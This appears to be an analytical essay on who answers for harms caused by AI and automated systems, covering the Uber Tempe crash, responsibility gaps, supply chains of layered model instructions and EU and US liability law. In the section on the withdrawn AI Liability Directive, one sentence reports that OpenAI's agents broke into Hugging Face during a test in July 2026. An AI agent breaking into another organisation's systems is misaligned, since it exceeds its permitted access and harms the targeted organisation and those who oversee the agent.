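Each of these decisions looks more defensible if another safeguard could be trusted. The engineers who delayed braking relied on the operator to step in, and the managers who removed the second person relied on the first to stay alert. Together, the decisions made the test's safety depend largely on one person staying attentive late at night on a familiar road.

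### Why only the operator faced charges

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's safety culture, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as other factors. Of its 19 findings, two concern the operator's inattention and eleven concern Uber's system and management.

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision on criminal charges to another county, according to a letter from the Yavapai County Attorney (2019). The Yavapai office concluded in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. It gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The NTSB did not adopt its report on Uber's safety organisation until eight months later. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with the victim's family.

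Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Her lawyer told the court, "There's responsibility involving everybody here," 12News reported.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the operator's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and its makers. Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to Tempe and also cite Elish's account of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised,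 and no certification covered how pilots and autopilot worked together, so the only malfunction left to find was the pilots'.

The Tempe crash fits this description in one respect, since the operator was the only person to face criminal charges. But unlike a crumple zone, she could choose how to act. Uber banned phone use while driving, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Kroll and colleagues use the term whether or not the operator could have prevented the failure, so applying it to her identifies who was blamed without showing that the blame was undeserved.

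The stronger complaint is that Uber was not prosecuted, although its managers had made the operator's lapse more likely and more dangerous. We also cannot tell from one famous case how often operators get the blame. Even in this case, the NTSB did not blame only the operator, and Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona within eight days of the crash.

Kroll and colleagues compare such cases with early factories, whose owners blamed injuries on careless workers. Engineers eventually designed machines that would not proceed until the worker had taken the necessary safety step. Uber made a milder change of this kind after the crash, installing a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, and putting a second person back in the car.

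### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for some of what a learning machine does. With an ordinary machine, he says, responsibility depends on whether it worked as its maker specified. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A product's instructions transfer control to the user by describing what the product will do.

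His argument that learning machines break this arrangement runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. What a learning machine does depends on what it has learned, which its makers cannot read. If it keeps learning in use, its surroundings shape it as well.
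3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control its particular outputs.
4. Often nobody can supervise it closely enough to intervene, because it works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks.
5. For some outputs, then, nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias describes a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias adds that such machines have to make mistakes to learn, and that society will not realistically stop using them.

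The weakest step is from the third premise to the conclusion. A company may be unable to predict a particular mistake and still know that mistakes will happen. Suppose a perception network misses one pedestrian in 100,000, and a fleet of cars passes 200,000 pedestrians a day. The company should expect about two misses a day, though it cannot say whom the network will miss. The company controls whether to send the cars out, how fast they go and what happens when the network misses someone. We hold drunk drivers responsible on similar grounds, although they do not know whom they will hit.

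Matthias anticipates part of this objection and replies that a statistic does not help to assign responsibility because it is no guarantee against error. But people can be responsible for taking a risk even when its outcome is not guaranteed. In a footnote, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It seems to be the main point for most companies that release AI systems, because the decision to release is the one they control.

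This objection does not close the gap completely. A company might test its product thoroughly, disclose the remaining risk and provide a sensible backup, and the product might still hurt someone. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame. However, Matthias accepts that this also happens with ordinary machines. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such cases more common, which is a good reason to arrange compensation for victims in advance.

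Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denied in a 2021 article that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argued that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology. Holding someone responsible can mean demanding an explanation or trying to change their future behaviour, as well as blaming them. This argument is persuasive when applied to the companies that build AI systems, which can explain themselves and change what they do. It is less useful to a victim who wants to know who deserves blame, because a company can fully explain an accident even when nobody was at fault.

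In the Tempe crash, the argument for a responsibility gap applies at most to the network's wrong labels. People could have chosen differently when they designed the system to discard the tracking record and delay braking, and when they sent out one operator instead of two.

### The problem of many hands

Even when the people who contributed to a harm could have foreseen it, there may be no single person responsible for all of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, writing about government officials. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum made it the first of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applies all four to machine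 learning.

In a responsibility gap, nobody knew enough or had enough control to deserve blame, whereas in the problem of many hands, several people each had some knowledge and some control. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, punishing people is unlikely to prevent the next one. But if six people could each have prevented it and each expected another to do so, giving one of them a clear duty to check might be enough to prevent it from happening again.

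The Tempe crash was mostly a case of many people sharing responsibility, and nearly all of them worked for Uber. The NTSB could therefore address the company as a whole and recommend that it finish setting up a proper safety management system. When the people responsible work for separate companies, they have no common management to receive such a recommendation.

### What each supplier can see

Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends an unsafe medicine. People blame the nurse whose job is to check its advice, and not the chatbot. Suppose (the details here are invented) that three organisations stand behind that chatbot:

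| Party | What it contributes | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and some standing instructions | Training data, its own tests | The hospital's instructions and patients |
| Software company | More instructions and a drug database | Its own tests, some of the model's answers | The training data, the developer's instructions |
| Hospital | Its own instructions, patient records | Problems that its staff report | Both companies' instructions |
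| Nurse | The final check | The patient and the answer on the screen | Nearly everything that produced the answer |

The developer tells the model to give short answers, the software company tells it to state the dose first, and the hospital tells it to leave out advice that staff already know. Each instruction might be harmless alone, but together they lead the model to omit a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. The hospital can see that the warning is missing. If it deletes its own instruction and the warning returns, it may reasonably conclude that its instruction caused the failure, although changing either of the others might also have restored the warning. The nurse has the least information of anyone in the table and is the most likely to be blamed.

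Companies add instructions to language models in layers. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can change a model's behaviour with its own instructions but cannot see anyone else's. It borrows the term *accountability horizon*, meaning the limit of what one party can see, from Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh. Their 2023 paper on algorithmic supply chains argues that responsibility for AI systems is spread across many organisations, linked by flows of data. Researchers still know fairly little about who supplies whom, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

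A supplier may keep quiet about a risk to protect commercial secrets, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives two further reasons why warnings may never reach the user. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when its component is combined with another supplier's. A contract can make a supplier disclose only the risks it has discovered, and the opacity of deep-learning systems means that more risks go undiscovered.

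### A named integrator

One remedy is to make the integrator responsible for the whole system. Victims and regulators would then know whom to approach, and the integrator would have a reason to test the components together and to demand information from suppliers. The integrator is also most likely to see how the components interact.

Naming an integrator does not by itself ensure accountability. In the Tempe case, everyone knew that Uber was the integrator, and prosecutors still declined to charge it. Accountability also requires a forum that can question the integrator and impose consequences.

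A smaller integrator, such as a ten-person software company that builds on a leading developer's model, cannot inspect the weights and has little power to negotiate. If it has to answer for every failure, it may become a crumple zone for the developer, as the nurse is for the hospital. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, rather than placing it all on one member of the chain.

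These proposals are compatible, because the integrator could compensate the victim first and then recover part of the cost from its suppliers. An injured patient would not have to work out which instruction removed the warning, though the companies would still have to do so among themselves.

### Shared logs

Dividing responsibility by what each party contributed and knew requires evidence of both. In Tempe, the operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Volvo's modules also recorded the car's speed and movements separately from Uber's system. The NTSB compared the two records and found them consistent, which gave it some protection against errors in either company's data.

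The hospital's suppliers could do something similar by attaching the same identifying number to every record of a request. Each would store the version of its component, the instructions it added, and what it received and passed on. To protect trade secrets, each could keep its own records and give the others only a *hash*, a short code calculated from the record. Changing the record would change the hash, so an investigator who later obtained the record could check whether anyone had altered it.

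A hash cannot show that the original record was complete or accurate. Storing full requests also creates a privacy risk, especially in a hospital. Shared logs help more with some faults than with others. They would show that three instructions had been combined in one request, but if the model had learned from its training data to omit warnings, they would show the omission but not its cause.

### Component documentation

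Documentation can include some information that logs leave out, such as where the training data came from and which uses the developer tested. Kroll and colleagues prefer traceable records to general disclosure. For the chatbot, a traceable record would show who decided that answers should be short, why, and which tests they ran afterwards.

They also warn that documentation can become a ritual, and that a lot of irrelevant or incorrect paperwork can be worse than none. Uber's experience supports this warning. The company had a written policy of testing operators for drugs before employment, at random and after crashes, but it never tested this operator, even after the crash. The NTSB did not think that drugs had impaired her, but the written policy was still weak evidence of what the company did.

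Supplier documentation is also limited when components interact. A developer can describe how its model behaves with the instructions it tried, but not with instructions a hospital has not yet written. Documentation is most useful if the integrator uses it to decide what to test and suppliers have to report later changes.

### Independent investigation

An independent investigator can look beyond the accountability horizon of any one company. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were all parties to the NTSB's Tempe investigation, and the NTSB used information from all three while criticising two of them. The NTSB also examined the regulators. It found that the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, did not require companies to submit safety assessments of their test programmes and did not evaluate the ones it received. There would have been little reason to examine NHTSA's oversight in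 a criminal trial of the operator.

The NTSB still depended on the companies for much of its evidence. Uber supplied the playback of its sensor data and ran the simulation in which its newer software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

In 2026 the NTSB began another such investigation, into a crash in which a driverless Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. Outside scrutiny of general-purpose AI is newer. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and fine them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). These powers could help investigators examine one supplier, but reconstructing a failure like the missing drug warning would also require records from the software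 company and the hospital.

Full investigations like the one in Tempe are too slow and expensive for most failures. They are probably most worthwhile after serious harm, or when the same failure keeps appearing in products from different companies, which may mean the companies share a supplier.

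## Proving defect and cause in court

Most people hurt by an AI system will have no investigation like the NTSB's to draw on. To get compensation they may have to sue, and a court will expect them to prove that a system they did not build and cannot inspect was defective, and that the defect hurt them.

### What an injured person must prove

A *claimant*, the person who sues, must normally prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant did something wrong or sold something unsafe, and that this caused the damage. In a *negligence* claim, she must show that somebody was careless, for example by releasing a model without testing it. In a *product liability* claim, she must show that the product was *defective*, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker may then have to pay even if it was careful.

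Damage is usually the easiest part to prove, because it can be shown without explaining how the system works. A broken wrist, for example, shows up on an X-ray. Damage that builds up slowly is harder to prove. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical school robot that adapts so well to one child that the child comes to prefer it to people.

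They also work through how an expert witness would try to prove defect and cause, assuming the best case for the claimant, in which the companies hand over their documents, training data and logs. In one invented accident, a city's cleaning robot hits a pushchair parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The expert might proceed like this:

1. She examines the raw sensor data. It looks normal, so she rules out jamming.
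2. She looks for the pushchair in the robot's list of detected objects, and it is missing.
3. She sees that the robot kept moving forward, which suggests that the missed detection led to the collision.
4. She tries to rule out other explanations, such as the pushchair rolling into the robot's path because nobody had put the brake on.

The second and third steps may be enough to establish an initial case, but only if the robot keeps a list of objects. In another of the accidents, a delivery drone hits a child. If one network turned the drone's sensor readings directly into rotor commands, there would be no list to check.

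Fernández Llorca and colleagues think it may be impossible to establish a clear causal link between a particular input and a harmful output. They add that a robot's maker might defend itself by showing that the robot would have behaved correctly in slightly different light.

Both points seem overstated. An expert could replay the recorded images through the network with a plain wall in place of the banner. If the network then detected the pushchair, she would know that the banner had mattered. And a robot that notices pushchairs only in good light is arguably defective, so the maker's demonstration could help the claimant. But the expert would need to run the network or have the maker run it for her, because she could not do this test with documents and logs alone.

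Having many suppliers is a bigger problem in a negligence claim, because the claimant has to show who was careless. The robot might have missed the pushchair because an update raised its confidence threshold to reduce false alarms. A supplier might have issued a correction late, the city's contractor might have installed it late, or a remote supervisor might have been looking elsewhere. The claimant could sue all of them and still fail to prove her case against any of them.

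### The revised Product Liability Directive

Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should ease the burden of proof on victims, but did not settle how. One way to do so is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law and explicitly includes software among products. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

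The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim. To decide whether a product was defective, a court must consider how people would foreseeably use it, how other connected products could affect it, and whether it can keep learning after release. A maker that can still update its software cannot escape liability by arguing that a software defect arose after the sale. It can also be liable for failing to issue an update needed for safety.

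Claimants still have to prove defect, damage and cause, but they get two kinds of help. The first is that the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal if the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

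The second is a set of *presumptions*, conclusions that the court must accept unless the defendant disproves them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
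| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last rule refers to technical and scientific complexity and fits neural networks well. The claimant must also show that her allegation is likely to be true, so opacity alone does not trigger the rule.

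The company that makes the final product is liable for damage caused by a defective component it built in. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective, unless it proves that the defect is due to the product's design or to instructions from the product's maker.

### A lawnmower with a bought-in model

Suppose a company in Munich sells a robot lawnmower that recognises people using a vision model from a supplier in Boston. The mower cuts a woman's hand while she is weeding her garden. The model assigned a 55% probability that her gloved hand belonged to a person, but the mower's maker had set the blade to stop only at 70%. The blade would have stopped if the maker had set the threshold at 50%, or if the supplier had trained the model on more pictures of gloves, which would have raised the probability to 90%.

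The woman knows none of this. Her claim might go as follows:

1. She sues the mower's maker, which is liable even if the defect lies in the supplier's model. She can add the supplier as a defendant. Because the supplier is outside the EU, whoever imported the model is also liable if the model was defective, and that may be the mower's maker itself.
2. She presents her medical records and photographs of the garden. The court finds her claim plausible and orders the maker to disclose the mower's logs, settings and test results.
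3. She argues that a mower that cuts a gardener's hand has obviously malfunctioned. The maker replies that the manual tells people to keep off the lawn. The court has to decide whether weeding near a working mower is foreseeable, and it probably is.
4. If the court does not accept that the malfunction was obvious, she turns to the rule on excessive difficulty. Her expert can see the figure of 55% in the logs but cannot explain it. To show that a defect is likely, the expert buys an identical mower and finds that it often fails to stop for a dummy hand in a glove.
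5. Once she has established a defect, causation is fairly easy. A cut hand is typical of a mower that fails to recognise people, so the court presumes the link.
6. The maker can try to rebut the presumptions, for example with a log showing that she picked the mower up while it was running. If her own carelessness contributed, the court may reduce her compensation.

The injured woman can win against the mower's maker without anyone deciding whether the model or the threshold was at fault. The dispute between the maker and the model's supplier is harder to settle, because the supplier will blame the threshold, the maker will blame the model, and each can point to a change the other could have made that would have prevented the injury.

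If two parties are both liable, the claimant can collect the whole sum from either. The one that pays can then try to recover some of it from the other under national law, but a manufacturer that has agreed by contract not to seek repayment from a small software supplier is bound by that agreement.

### When and where the new rules apply

The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so for years injured people's rights may depend on when their devices reached the market.

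EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many are behind. As of August, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's parliament had not received a government bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The directive does not apply directly, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may not be able to rely on the new presumptions against a company.

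The national laws will also differ on whether a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list Germany and eight other countries that have kept this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. An AI developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model would learn. That would often be a weak argument, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and testing can reveal faulty behaviour that nobody predicted or can explain.

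Disclosure rules also vary. Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile information it already has into new documents, while Finland's would not. Neither rule, as Freeman and colleagues describe it, clearly gives an expert the right to run the model on altered inputs, although such tests may provide the most useful evidence about a neural network.

The rule on excessive difficulty may also vary between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which might conflict with the directive because countries generally cannot adopt stricter or looser rules than it sets. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

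### What the AI Act requires of each company

The EU's AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, mostly before anyone is hurt, and gives victims no right to compensation. Many of these duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain regulated products.

The *provider*, which puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name, has most of the duties. It has to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. A *deployer*, such as an employer that uses the system, has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and retain the logs it controls. A deployer or distributor that substantially modifies the system, or puts its own name on it, can take on the provider's duties.

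The Act also requires a component supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, though many free and open-source components are exempt. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them. These rules could let integrators find out more about the components and models they use.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most of those for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the omnibus delayed a core part of the Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal for that package, the high-risk rules would apply no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by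 EU safety laws.

The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective, but claimants cannot rely on a rule that does not yet apply. The duty to design systems that keep logs also matters because courts can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, and a maker that never recorded what its model detected has little to disclose.

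### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, covering negligence claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

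On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable and do not call it innovative.

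On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Parts of it had not yet taken effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had argued at a summit in Dublin the week before that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir.

The Product Liability Directive will soon treat the maker of a defective AI product much like the maker of a defective charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. Her point about testing is stronger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Hugging Face cannot claim under the directive because it is a company. The agents were also running in a test, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The AI Act lets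 regulators fine a developer after such an incident, but the fine does not go to the victim.

Kokalari's side can reply that ordinary negligence law still applies, and that a new law would add costs before anyone knows how well the existing ones work. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but claimants would still face the problem of proof that the withdrawn directive was meant to ease. The two sides do not divide neatly by party or industry. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

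### A jury verdict against Tesla

State law governs most product liability in the United States, and juries decide many of the cases. One of the best-known verdicts about a driver-assistance system concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. According to Electrek, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at over 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

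In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. Another $200 million in punitive damages brought the total Tesla owed to $243 million.

The jury had unusually good evidence about the system. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, which made it harder to blame the crash on a complete failure of the perception network. The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep them attentive, an argument a jury can assess without understanding the network's weights.

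The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had found the data on a chip from the car. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its own servers. Under the European directive, if a defendant fails to disclose such evidence, a court can presume on that basis alone that the product was defective.

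European rules would also have divided the compensation differently. A manufacturer remains fully liable even if someone other than the victim, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. Tesla could therefore have owed the victims their full compensation, and then tried to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Florida award.

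Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the US Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, especially since the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Business groups led by the Chamber object that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

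The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

### Compensation without locating the fault

Supporters of presumptions argue that a court can decide who should pay without finding the fault inside a system. This is largely right for claims against the company that sells the final product. Whether a mower is safe enough depends on how it behaves around people, which a claimant can show by testing it from outside. Similarly, the Tesla jury did not have to find a faulty weight in the neural network.

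The presumptions matter most when behaviour is less clear, but in those cases they also make some companies pay for damage they did not cause. Suppose 100 claimants can each show a 60% chance that a defect caused their injury, and nobody can prove more. If courts count 60% as "likely" and the companies cannot rebut the presumption, all 100 claimants win, including about 40 whose injuries had some other cause. Requiring near certainty would instead defeat all 100 claims, including about 60 good ones. Making companies pay wrongly seems easier to defend than turning away good claims, because companies can insure themselves and spread the cost across their customers. They are also better placed to collect evidence of whether a defect caused the injury.

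That defence is weaker for component suppliers. The Boston company may know little about how the mower uses its model, yet it must prove that the mower's design was responsible. If it can't and the mower's maker goes bankrupt, it could owe the woman the full damages, although either company could have prevented the injury and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Large suppliers can partly protect themselves with contracts that give them access to the integrator's logs and settings, but they cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

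One drawback of joint liability is that a small integrator can have to pay for another company's mistake. If the defect came from the model and the supplier is in Boston with no assets in Europe, the Munich company may compensate the woman and recover nothing. Without joint liability, however, the woman would have to pursue the supplier herself, and she is less able to do that than the company that chose it.

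Compensation also does little to help engineers find what to repair. A company that expects more claims has a reason to investigate, and the directive removes one reason to avoid investigating, because a later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. But the company may choose the cheapest change that stops the claims. The mower's maker could lower its threshold to 50%, accept that the mower will sometimes stop for a shrub, and never tell the supplier about the gloves. Every other machine that uses the model would then still have the same weakness.
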